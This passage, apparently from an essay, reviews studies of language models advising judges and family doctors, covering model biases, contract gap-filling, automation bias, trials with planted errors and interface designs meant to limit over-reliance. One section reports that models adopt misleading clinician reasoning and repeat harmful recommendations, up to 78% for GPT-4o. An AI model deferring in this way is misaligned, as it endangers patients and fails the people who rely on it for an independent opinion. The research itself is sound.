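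These results don't show that models are easier to sway than people. In *Judge Dread?*, an article for Irish lawyers, Suttle (2026) says that nobody knows how human judges would compare, because finding out would mean experimenting on them. He is concerned that some parties can afford better advocates than others. A tenant who writes her own submissions could lose to a landlord with good lawyers, or just a better chatbot, even if the merits are equal.

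### Victims and prestigious defendants

In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested language models for two biases that psychologists have found in people, a tendency to see victims as more moral than others and to let prestige affect unrelated judgements. The models were GPT-5 in its Instant and Thinking versions, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025. Liu, who was at a high school in New Jersey, adapted cases from earlier research and changed the details so that the models could not simply recall them. Each model answered each version of a case ten times, except where it refused to answer.

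In one pair of cases, a student lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. The student acts the same way in both, but every model rated her moral character higher when she was the victim, by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale. People in the earlier research rated her 0.5 points higher.

Liu also reports that the models did not rate a sexual-assault victim lower for having at first consented to intimacy, whereas people tend to think less of such a victim. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because three of the five models refused to rate the comparison case, in which the victim had never consented. The two GPT-5 versions rated both victims at 9.0, the top of the scale, so the victim who had never consented could not have scored higher.

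Prestige had mixed effects. All five models awarded more to employees who won a discrimination claim against a prestigious company than against an ordinary one. GPT-5 Thinking's average award rose from $13.9 million to $21.8 million, while Gemini's roughly tripled, from $24.3 million to $74.5 million, matching Liu's figure for human decisions. Some of the increase could be legitimate if employees of prestigious companies lose higher salaries. In an embezzlement case, DeepSeek gave a doctor about a year more in prison than a receptionist for the same crime, while the other models that answered showed little difference. An expert witness's university had less effect on the models than on people.

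The comparison with people is rough, because the human figures come from separate studies with different materials, and several concern jurors or members of the public. The variation within the models' own answers is more worrying. When asked to rate the likelihood of a death sentence from 1 to 10, models gave ratings from 3 to 9. A judge who asks once sees only one rating and cannot tell that the next might be very different.

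### Recovering a hidden contract term

Models did much better in a test with a recorded answer and a long document to work from. When a contract doesn't cover an event that later happens, a court may have to supply the missing term. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, imitated this by hiding a term that the parties had negotiated in real contracts. Readers saw the rest of the contract and a situation in which the term would apply, then had to predict the hidden term. Members of the public were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Law students did barely better, and experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time. The models were right 88% of the time.

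The parties had written down the correct interpretation, so the researchers could compare the models' answers with it. Critics of their earlier work had said that no experiment could do this for a legal text, because nobody has the correct interpretation. The models were also using the contract itself, since their accuracy fell when the researchers withheld it and their predictions changed accordingly when the researchers rewrote contracts to favour the other party. The models also did well on more than 100 further contracts.

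But Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals are structured, and only one-third from the wording of the contract. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal and correct about 60% of the time when it was unusual, which was still better than any human group.

Models from different developers, given different prompts, kept returning the same answer. A court would usually be right to treat this agreement as confirmation when a contract term is normal. The agreement is weaker confirmation when the term is unusual, because models with the same expectations about normal deals tend to miss the same exceptions.

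A real gap also differs from a hidden term because the parties may never have agreed on the point. Arbel and Hoffman argue that what works for terms the parties wrote probably works for many they might have written, at least where they did not deliberately leave the point open. This is plausible where the parties overlooked the point, but the experiment cannot test it because the parties had agreed on every hidden term. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that courts treat a model's prediction as ordinary evidence, which the other side can contest.

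### From a test score to a real case

Researchers test models on primary care similarly, by giving a model and clinicians the same vignettes and marking both sets of answers. Rutunda and colleagues, writing in *Nature Health*, and Mwaniki and colleagues, working in Kenya, have made such comparisons with locally written vignettes. Local vignettes matter because the likely causes of a fever vary by place, as do the tests and drugs a clinic has. A model that does well on cases from a rich country could still recommend a scan that the nearest hospital in a poorer country cannot perform.

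Even in a local vignette, someone has already done part of the doctor's work by questioning the patient, or imagining doing so, and deciding which facts to include. If a vignette about a sore knee mentions that the patient has lost weight, the writer has already picked out that fact, and the model only has to work out what it means. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do with notes from a hurried GP who had not asked about weight.

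The legal tests start at an even later stage of the decision. Suttle and Lillis had OpenAI's o1 model (December 2024) condense the judges' own opinions into three paragraphs of facts, so the models never had to decide which witness to believe, which is the judge's main task in many trials.

Scoring a model's answers also requires a right answer, which value-laden medical questions and split appeals lack. In the persuadability study, the real judges had disagreed in all 15 appeals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a statistically significant preference for one side in 13 of them when its advocates had not seen the original arguments, but a researcher can't score that preference as right or wrong.

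Models can instead be scored on how well they predict what a court will do. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, all released in 2025, on every case argued on the merits in the US Supreme Court's October 2025 term. Some aspects of the decisions were surprisingly predictable, but the usual performance measures overstated how well the models did. A forecast is more useful to a lawyer advising a client than to a judge, who can learn from it what her colleagues will probably decide but not whether they will be right.

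Finally, nobody in these tests has to decide whether to believe the model. In the contract experiment, a lawyer who adopted every prediction would have raised her score from 59% to 88%. But a lawyer reading the contract would not adopt every prediction. Relying on her own sense of what is normal, she might accept a wrong prediction because the term is standard, or reject a correct one because the term is unusual. How often each happens depends on the lawyer as well as the model, so researchers have to study how professionals respond to the model's answers, as several have now done with doctors.

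## Controlled experiments on how professionals use advice

Doctors with access to a more accurate model can still be less accurate than the model alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial with 50 physicians trained in family medicine, internal medicine or emergency medicine. Each had an hour for up to six vignettes. One group could use OpenAI's GPT-4 alongside the usual reference sources, and the other had only those sources. Graders marked the diagnoses each doctor considered, the findings for and against them, and the proposed next steps. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who did not have it.

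Most of the model's advantage therefore did not show up in the doctors' answers. Some doctors may have rejected good advice, while others may have asked poor questions or hardly used the model, and total scores don't distinguish between these explanations. The marking scheme also gave credit for listing findings, which a model does at length and a doctor in a hurry may skip, so the 16-point difference may overstate how much better GPT-4 was at diagnosis itself.

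Goh and colleagues' second trial, published in 2025, tested 92 physicians on managing patients rather than diagnosing them. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from models, reports that the physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. It also reports that in a 2026 study by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved whether the model gave its opinion before or after theirs, but again did not clearly beat the model. A review by Wang and colleagues, also cited in *AI Consilium*, found that clinicians with a model do better on average, though the gain varies widely and journals may be more likely to publish successes than failures.

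These are all net effects, so they don't show the cases that the tool made worse separately. The same is true of the rise from 80 to 90 right answers in the earlier hypothetical example.

### Answers that changed

Before language models arrived, Goddard and colleagues ran an experiment in which GPs made prescribing decisions with advice from a computer program. They recorded how many decisions changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong.

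In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering alone, the doctors saw the answers of CORA, a retrieval-augmented tool built on a language model, and the passages it cited. They then rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

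The paper's counts allow a fuller breakdown of the 736 decisions:

| | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor was right at first** | 473 decisions, 6 changed to a wrong answer | 48 decisions, 17 changed to a wrong answer |
| **Doctor was wrong at first** | 171 decisions, 110 changed to the right answer | 44 decisions, none changed to the right answer |

Doctors over-relied on CORA when they gave up 17 right answers after it gave wrong advice. They under-relied on it more often, keeping 61 wrong answers when CORA had the right one. They would have been right in 87.5% of decisions if they had always followed CORA, and in 94% if they had always known when to follow it. Under-reliance also occurs outside experiments, as when clinical officers in Kenya ignored some of AI Consult's alerts.

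The doctors accepted 64% of CORA's right answers when their own had been wrong, but only 35% of its wrong answers when their own had been right. Whether they accepted a wrong answer depended heavily on the citations. They gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one passage supported the wrong one, but in only 2 of 25 when they thought none did. No passage could have established a wrong answer, so the doctors were probably reacting to text that covered the right disease or drug but did not settle the question. Sources make advice easier to check, as the case for retrieval assumes, but they misled some of these doctors even though the doctors checked them.

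That finding rests on small numbers. Chanda and colleagues did not control how good the citations looked, so some other feature of those questions may have made both the passages and the wrong answers convincing. No group answered twice without seeing CORA, so some of the improvement may come from having a second look. The experiment probably overstates how well doctors would do in practice, because it made them judge every citation before answering, a step that a busy GP can skip.

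Clinical training seems to give some protection against persuasive explanations. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary-care physicians, used a dermatology tool that explained its reasoning. Fluent explanations made laypeople trust the tool whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker in people with more training, but it did not disappear.

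### Family doctors in simulated consultations

Doctors answering written questions do not have to find out what is wrong with the patient. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had doctors do some of this work in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family physicians each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, which were language models instructed to answer only what the doctor asked. In 140 of the 260 consultations, a separate AI assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions to ask. In the other 120, the doctors had no help of any kind. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses for each patient.

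The right diagnosis was among the doctors' three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. The doctors' first choice was also right more often with the assistant, but that difference could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% (35 seconds) longer.

The researchers also had the assistant generate hidden suggestions in the unassisted consultations, to measure how often doctors make the same mistake as the tool without seeing its answer. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of the consultations where they could see its suggestions and 38.8% of those where they could not. Only the 17-point difference can be attributed to the tool's influence, and with so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 37 points.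 Without the hidden suggestions, the 55.8% would have looked like severe over-reliance, even though the doctors would have made many of those errors anyway.

The assistant appeared to help most on the hardest cases and among the doctors who did worst alone. Accuracy rose by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and fell by 8 points in the easiest. These figures need some caution, because the researchers used the same unassisted results to judge difficulty and ability and to measure improvement. A case that several doctors happened to miss would count as hard, and would then seem to improve with the assistant even if the assistant had no effect. If the loss on easy cases is real, it matters a great deal in general practice, because the researchers chose difficult cases and most of a GP's patients are more straightforward.

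The study has other limits. The unassisted doctors could not look things up, as GPs can in practice. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, both now old models, and at least one author is affiliated with its maker, Medsys AI.

### Advice with deliberate errors

Researchers can measure the effect of wrong advice more directly by planting errors in it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial that did this with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes using conventional sources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate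 errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (Lahore University of Management Sciences), describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

Three graders marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025) used a scoring scheme set in advance, with points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final choice and the next steps. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) of 8.3 to 19.7 points in the preprint. For the final diagnosis alone, the adjusted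 difference was 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six vignettes, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on each flawed case was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among doctors who read a flawed recommendation.

The comparison group received error-free advice rather than no advice, so the trial measures how much wrong advice lowered scores but cannot show whether the doctors would have done better without ChatGPT. Doctors in the flawed group still received three good recommendations and might have outscored doctors working alone. The flawed advice was also wrong in half of all cases, far more often than a useful tool should be. At a loss of 28 points per flawed case, a tool that was wrong in one case in 20 would lower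 the average score by about 1.4 points, if doctors trusted it no more than these doctors did.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong, and that of the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much of the readers' trust came from them.

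### Wrong advice from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A doctor may also abandon the right diagnosis after hearing a confident but mistaken opinion from a respected colleague. On this view, the trial shows that bad advice misleads doctors, but it did not test the claim about machines implied by the term "automation bias".

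The objection is correct that the trial cannot separate the two explanations, but a different design could. Researchers would give doctors the same wrong recommendation, telling some that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a specialist or a reference book. A control group would get no recommendation. If every label caused the same loss, the problem would be wrong information in general. If the ChatGPT label caused a larger loss, the excess could reasonably be called automation bias. Researchers could also record whether the doctors opened another source before answering, to see whether they check a machine's advice less than a person's.

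The harm to the patient is the same under either explanation, but the remedy may differ. Teaching doctors to be wary of machines makes sense if they trust machines too much, but if they trust all plausible advice too much, a more accurate tool or an easier way to check its output would probably help more. The doctors in Pakistan had already taken a course on evaluating a model's output, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a follow-up trial with 72 physicians that tested reminding doctors to be more careful.

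Another set of experiments tested whether doctors would drop a wrong classification once they saw what happened to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) analysed the decisions of 223 physicians who took part online, 62 of them in general medicine. Each treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An "AI" had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The labels were fixed and involved no language model. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

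In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others, so they withheld a useful drug from many patients without good reason. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

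In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of those labelled less sensitive. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both. They had evidence that the drug did not work, since each physician left on average about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen most of them recover.

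The result qualifies the earlier point that doctors, unlike judges, often find out whether they were right. This feedback helps only if the doctor compares the patients she treated with those she did not, and people do this poorly when a label has already shaped their expectations. A real GP would have less evidence, with only a few similar patients spread over months. But she would know much more about each patient than a single label conveys, and Vinas and colleagues advise caution about applying findings from such an artificial task to real decisions.

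The experiments also lend some support to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. Neither experiment included a group that saw the same labels without any mention of AI. But the team had earlier run the task with members of the public, without describing the classification as AI-based, and had seen the same pattern. In the first experiment, the physicians' opinions of AI did not predict how far they followed the labels. Both findings suggest that an official-looking classification from any source might have had much the same effect.

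### Gains and losses in 1,000 cases

Newer models make fewer mistakes than the ones in these trials. That should reduce the harm from following their advice, unless people respond by checking it less.

Only two groups of cases matter. In the first, of size *G*, the person alone would be wrong and the tool is right. In the other, of size *L*, the person alone would be right and the tool is wrong. If the person follows a share *g* of the good advice in the first group and a share *b* of the bad advice in the other, then:

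errors corrected = *g* × *G*

right decisions spoiled = *b* × *L*

The tool breaks even when these are equal, which happens when *b* = *g* × *G* / *L*.

In an invented example, a GP working alone gets 800 of 1,000 cases right. Her tool gives good advice in 80 of the 200 cases she would get wrong and bad advice in 120 of the 800 she would get right, so it is right in 760 cases, fewer than she is. She checks the advice carefully, following 60% of the good advice and 20% of the bad. This corrects 48 errors and turns 24 right decisions into wrong ones, for a net gain of 24. She would break even if she followed 40% of the bad advice, which would introduce 48 errors.

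A new version of the tool then halves the bad advice in cases she would get right on her own, from 120 to 60. If she checks as carefully as before, her net gain rises to 36, and the break-even point moves from 40% to 80%. But suppose she comes to trust the better tool and starts to follow 90% of its advice, good or bad.

| Invented example | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Net gain | Break-even share of bad advice |
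|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool, careful checking | 48 | 24 | +24 | 40% |
| Old tool, little checking | 72 | 108 | −36 | 60% |
| New tool, careful checking | 48 | 12 | +36 | 80% |
| New tool, little checking | 72 | 54 | +18 | None |

The last row has no break-even point because the new tool gives only 60 pieces of bad advice in such cases. Even if she followed them all, she would spoil fewer decisions than the 72 she corrects, so the tool can no longer make her worse overall. But the upgrade has reduced her net gain from 24 to 18 and more than doubled the number of patients for whom the tool spoiled a right decision, from 24 to 54. The supplier could still truthfully report that the tool's accuracy had risen from 76% to 82%.

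By the same calculation, someone who follows good and bad advice equally often gains only if *G* is larger than *L*, meaning that the tool is right more often than she is. If the tool is less accurate than she is, she can benefit only if she can tell good advice from bad, as the careful GP did with the old version.

The dermatology experiment was a favourable case, with *G* at 171 and *L* at 48, so the doctors would have improved their accuracy even if they had accepted every wrong answer. But they were right only 71% of the time on their own. A GP who already gets nearly all her routine cases right has few errors for a tool to correct and many right decisions that it could turn into wrong ones. This would explain the apparent loss on easy cases in the Spanish simulation.

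Counting cases also treats all errors as equal. If most of the decisions that advice corrects are about which skin cream to prescribe, but it also leads a doctor to miss a heart attack, a positive total is not reassuring. A health service could weight each case by the potential harm, but it would then need to know which kinds of error its doctors catch, and none of these experiments is large enough to show that.

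### Judges and law students

Comparable experiments with judges are hard to find. The obvious design would show some judges a model's proposed outcome or draft judgment and have others decide the same case without it. This could test for the main worry, anchoring, which is the tendency of later estimates to stay close to the first number seen. A proposed sentence of six years might move a judge towards six even if she rejects the reasons given for it. The anchor could also be arbitrary, since Liu found that a model asked the same question twice may give very different numbers.

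The closest evidence comes from law students. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a randomised trial with about 100 second- and third-year students at the University of Minnesota. Their tasks included writing a memo that drew together the law from a set of legal materials. Using AI improved their overall performance by nearly 60%. In the final phase, all the students used AI to revise their memos. According to University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, weak drafts often got better, but some strong ones got worse, apparently because students let the AI's revisions replace their own careful thinking.

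This looks like the pattern among the Spanish doctors, and the evidence for it has a similar weakness. A very high score is usually partly due to luck, in the writing or the marking, so the next version tends to score lower however the student revises it. Because every student revised with AI, there was no comparison group to show how much of the decline would have happened anyway. If AI did cause some of the decline, that matters for courts, because an experienced judge's draft is more likely to resemble the strong ones.

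The rates at which doctors follow bad advice don't necessarily apply to judges. Having to hear both sides and write reasons may help a judge notice bad advice, but her lack of feedback on past decisions may make it harder.

Researchers could at least repeat the medical experiments for some legal questions, such as choice of law, which has an accepted answer that the judges in the car-accident experiment often got wrong. Advice from a model that nearly always applied the law correctly could correct many of their errors and would rarely spoil a right decision. Split appeals have no accepted answer, so researchers couldn't count corrected and spoiled decisions, but they could still measure influence. They could randomly give judges a proposal in favour of the tenant, a proposal in favour of the landlord, or none. If 70% of judges found for the tenant after the first and 40% after the second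 (invented figures), then the decisions of at least 30 judges in every 100 would have depended on which proposal they saw. Telling half of the judges that the proposal came from a law clerk would show whether it matters that a machine wrote it.

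## Ways of presenting advice that keep people judging for themselves

A clinic or court that can't improve a model can still choose when the model's advice appears and what appears beside it. The goal is to gain more from lowering *b*, the share of bad advice that people follow, than is lost from any drop in *g*, the share of good advice they follow. This is difficult because a doctor who becomes more suspicious of all the model's advice will reject good advice too.

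Two invented cases help show where each measure fits badly. In one, a judge has ten minutes to decide whether a man charged with burglary should await trial at home or in jail, and a tool suggests jail. In the other, a 55-year-old woman tells her GP about chest pain that began that morning, and a tool suggests a strained muscle.

### A stated accuracy and a traffic light

One measure is to tell people how far to trust the advice. The Lahore team that had planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations tested this in a second randomised trial, which *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reported in June 2026. The 72 physicians had at least ten hours of training in language models, which was an entry requirement according to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*. Each worked through six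 vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

One group of doctors saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The benchmark figure was meant to set a sensible general level of trust, while the colour directed attention to the recommendations that most needed checking. Graders who did not know which group each doctor was in scored those who saw these cues 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

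That result averages three cases with wrong advice and three with right advice. If all six count equally, the effects in the two groups must add up to about 15 points, but many combinations would give that total. The table shows three hypothetical combinations and what each would mean for a tool that is wrong only 5% of the time.

| Invented split | Wrong advice | Right advice | Average in the trial | Average at 5% wrong advice |
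|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues help with both | +10.2 | +5.0 | +7.6 | +5.3 |
| Cues help only with wrong advice | +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| Cues also put doctors off right advice | +20.2 | −5.0 | +7.6 | −3.7 |

The first row is possible because a green light could persuade a doctor to accept good advice she would otherwise have rejected. In the last row, the same cues would make doctors worse in ordinary practice. The cues helped on average in the trial, where half of the advice was wrong, but that doesn't show they would help with a tool accurate enough to buy.

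The ratings came from three other language models, each from a different family, and the display showed their mean. A real tool could do the same, since the method doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. But it would have to run three more models for each recommendation and perhaps send the patient's details to three more companies.

The ratings might not be as good in practice. The researchers had inserted the errors, and a second model may spot an inserted error more easily than one that models tend to make by themselves. Models from different developers can also make the same mistake, as in the contract experiment, and that mistake would get a green light.

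False alarms are another problem. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If 500 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the light turns red 450 times, and 400 of those warnings are justified. If only 50 are wrong, it turns red 135 times, and 95 of those are false alarms. A GP who finds that most red lights are false alarms will probably stop looking at them.

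For the woman with chest pain, a red light beside "strained muscle" could be valuable. A green light would be worth less than it seems, because the rating models have only what the GP has typed. The measure works much less well for the bail decision. Nobody can measure how accurately the tool identifies people who need to be in jail, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. If three models agreed on "jail", the judge would see a green light, even though the agreement might only reflect a shared leaning.

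### A pop-up in the patient record

Another approach is to slow people down, which researchers have called "cognitive forcing". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021, before the current chatbots, that such measures could reduce over-reliance on AI. Designers also use the word "friction" for a feature that deliberately interrupts the user.

Hallaert, Albrecq and colleagues at the University of Namur in Belgium tested two versions of mock-up patient-record software with ten GPs (*Unseen but Influential*, 2026). Each GP entered notes on two written cases and clicked a button for a diagnosis. In one version, the diagnosis appeared at once. In the other, a pop-up first reminded the GP of their responsibility, and the software then asked whether they agreed with the diagnosis. In both versions, the GPs could edit the diagnosis and had to write a treatment plan.

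Seven of the ten GPs changed the diagnosis in the version with the pop-up, and three of those seven also changed it in the version without. The other three GPs changed nothing in either. The difference was barely statistically significant in the researchers' test (*p* = 0.0455), but that test is unreliable for such small numbers. Only four GPs behaved differently in the two versions, and if the pop-up had no effect, all four would still differ in the same direction one time in eight. The study also didn't assess whether the changes were correct, so some GPs may have replaced a good diagnosis with a worse one.

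The GPs' comments are more informative. All ten criticised the suggestions, and four found them too focused on hospital medicine. But some accepted a diagnosis they disagreed with, and two reasoned backwards to reconcile it with their own. None noticed a difference between the two versions. Two complained that the output depended too heavily on what they had entered, although the researchers had generated it in advance without using the GPs' notes. Hallaert and colleagues also suspect that prefilling the diagnosis on the form encourages passive acceptance, so they recommend leaving it blank, which would be an easy change to make.

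Doctors may not learn anything new from a pop-up reminding them that they are responsible for the decision. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a qualitative study of GP trainees in Germany, one participant said, "I just need to have seen it, but I make the decision." Other trainees thought that the breadth of general practice and the lack of colleagues to ask made it easier to accept AI suggestions without checking them enough. A pop-up does not change either of those conditions.

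Each Namur GP saw the pop-up only once. A GP who sees it 30 times a day will probably dismiss it, even when a patient has chest pain, so a clinic would do better to reserve it for dangerous complaints. In the bail case, asking the judge whether she agrees adds little, because she must already give reasons. The software could instead require her to enter a fact about this defendant that supports jail, though she might copy one from the tool if she has a long list of hearings.

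### Deciding before the advice appears

A doctor who records her own view before seeing the model's answer can compare the two, and the answer can't shape her first impression. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026) with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. In one group, 43 physicians answered each vignette before consulting a customised version of GPT-4. The other 27 saw its analysis from the start. In both groups, the tool could also show where the doctor and the model disagreed and criticise each diagnosis.

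The physicians who decided first scored 75% before seeing the advice and 82% after, while those who saw it from the start scored 85%. The three-point gap could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the advice from the start was 8.9 points ahead, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 16. After the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, deciding first took 723 seconds a case, about 15% longer than the 631 seconds for the other group.

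The model alone scored 87%, so physicians gained by going along with it, which made deciding first look bad. Because most of the advice was good and the researchers planted no errors, the trial can't show which order protects people better from bad advice. Deciding first did not fully protect physicians, since their scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they saw the advice, though they rose in 52.

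The order also affected the model's answers. Physicians who decided first pasted their answers into the tool along with the case, and the tool was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the model's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model had not seen a physician's answers. The tool was therefore often repeating the physician's opinion instead of providing a second one. Software could prevent this by sending the model only the case and storing its answer before showing it the physician's.

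In a chest-pain consultation, the tool's most useful contribution may be a question the GP hasn't asked, and a strict rule that she record her own diagnosis before seeing any output would delay it. She could let the tool suggest questions early and hide its diagnosis until she has recorded her own. In court, the judge has to hear both sides before she records a view. Recording it before she sees the tool's output seems practical when she has a week to consider a sentence, but with ten minutes for a bail decision, she may write down whatever comes to mind and then look at the tool.

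### A critic instead of an adviser

A decision aid can criticise the doctor's plan instead of proposing one, so the doctor receives objections rather than an answer to copy. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same trial, cites two systems from 1983 that worked this way. The tool tested in the trial both proposed and criticised, so the trial can't show what the criticism contributed.

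A model that critiques a doctor's plan is useful only if it notices when the plan is wrong. Lopez, Everett and colleagues tested eight models, in 21 configurations, on 61 difficult published cases in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026). Some prompts included an expert's reasoning, and others included misleading reasoning that omitted the right diagnosis and recommended unsuitable next steps. The misleading reasoning made the models 5.4 percentage points less likely, on average, to list the right diagnosis. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while the rate for Gemini 3 Pro, a much newer model, barely fell.

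The models also repeated the bad recommendations. On average, they repeated 32% of those that clinicians had put in the most harmful category, which could lead to death. GPT-4o repeated 78% of them and Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, 11%. Lopez and colleagues then ran each case 20 times and kept only recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs, which cut the average from 32% to 5% but took 20 times as much computing. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure takes less computing, and it recovered the lost accuracy in the three models they tried it on. A GP can do this by writing "I'm not sure about this" instead of "I think it's muscular".

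Those prompts asked for a fresh analysis, so a model told to look for faults might do better. It might also find fault with a sound plan. Almost every case of chest pain has an alarming alternative explanation, and a model that always mentions one could lead doctors to send many patients to hospital unnecessarily. It would be more useful if it had to name the finding that would rule out the alternative.

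The measure suits sentencing better than most of the others do. A judge who has drafted her reasons can ask the model for the losing side's best reply, and she can benefit from it even if there is no agreed right answer. The measure is harder to use in bail decisions, because if the model produces a new argument for jail, a ten-minute hearing may leave the defence no time to answer it.

### Sources that the reader can open

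Links to sources need to be easy to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, reports that people defer to a tool more when its output is harder to verify. The dermatology experiment with CORA made checking about as easy as possible by showing the passages on screen and highlighting the relevant sentences.

Sources did help the doctors in that experiment to accept good advice. When their own answer was wrong and CORA's was right, they switched 77% of the time if they thought a passage supported CORA, and 34% of the time if they thought none did. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting passage, and on 66% of the others. A doctor who trusts an answer that seems well supported will therefore usually be right, which helps to explain why she is easily misled in the few cases where the support is illusory.

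Chanda and colleagues suggest warning users when the search found little, marking whether a passage proves the answer or merely concerns the same subject, and requiring an explicit check before a doctor changes her answer. They did not test these ideas, and marking passages this way needs software that can tell proof from relevance, which is close to the original problem.

Opening the sources a model cites can't establish that a particular patient's chest pain comes from a strained muscle. A guideline may describe that kind of pain correctly, but the GP still has to examine the patient and perhaps record an ECG. Checking sources works much better for a rule of law, such as the maximum sentence for burglary, but no document can show whether a particular defendant will return for trial.

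### Several options, or none

Three of the Namur GPs wanted a list of possible diagnoses with confidence levels instead of a detailed justification. The experiment by Lopez and colleagues supports giving doctors a list. GPT-5 at its higher reasoning settings included the right diagnosis in its list in about 82% of cases but ranked it first in only about 58%, so a tool that displayed only the first choice would have hidden many correct answers. The doctor still has to pick the right diagnosis from the list, and the experiment did not test whether doctors can do this.

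A list that puts "strained muscle" first can still mislead the GP with the chest-pain patient. Ordering the list by danger instead of probability would put heart attack first, but would also cause more false alarms. For bail, the tool could list release, release with conditions and jail, with the best argument for each. This reflects the judge's choice better than a single recommendation does, but she may not think of an option the list omits, such as a place in a supervised hostel.

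The last option is to withhold advice most of the time. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes an experiment by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. An image-reading program outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, but its advice did not improve their performance on average because they gave it too little weight. The advice helped when the radiologist was unsure and the program was confident, and did harm when the program was unsure. Rajpurkar proposes showing advice only to clinicians who are unsure. This would save time and spare clinicians some bad advice, but a GP who is confidently wrong about a strained muscle would get no help.

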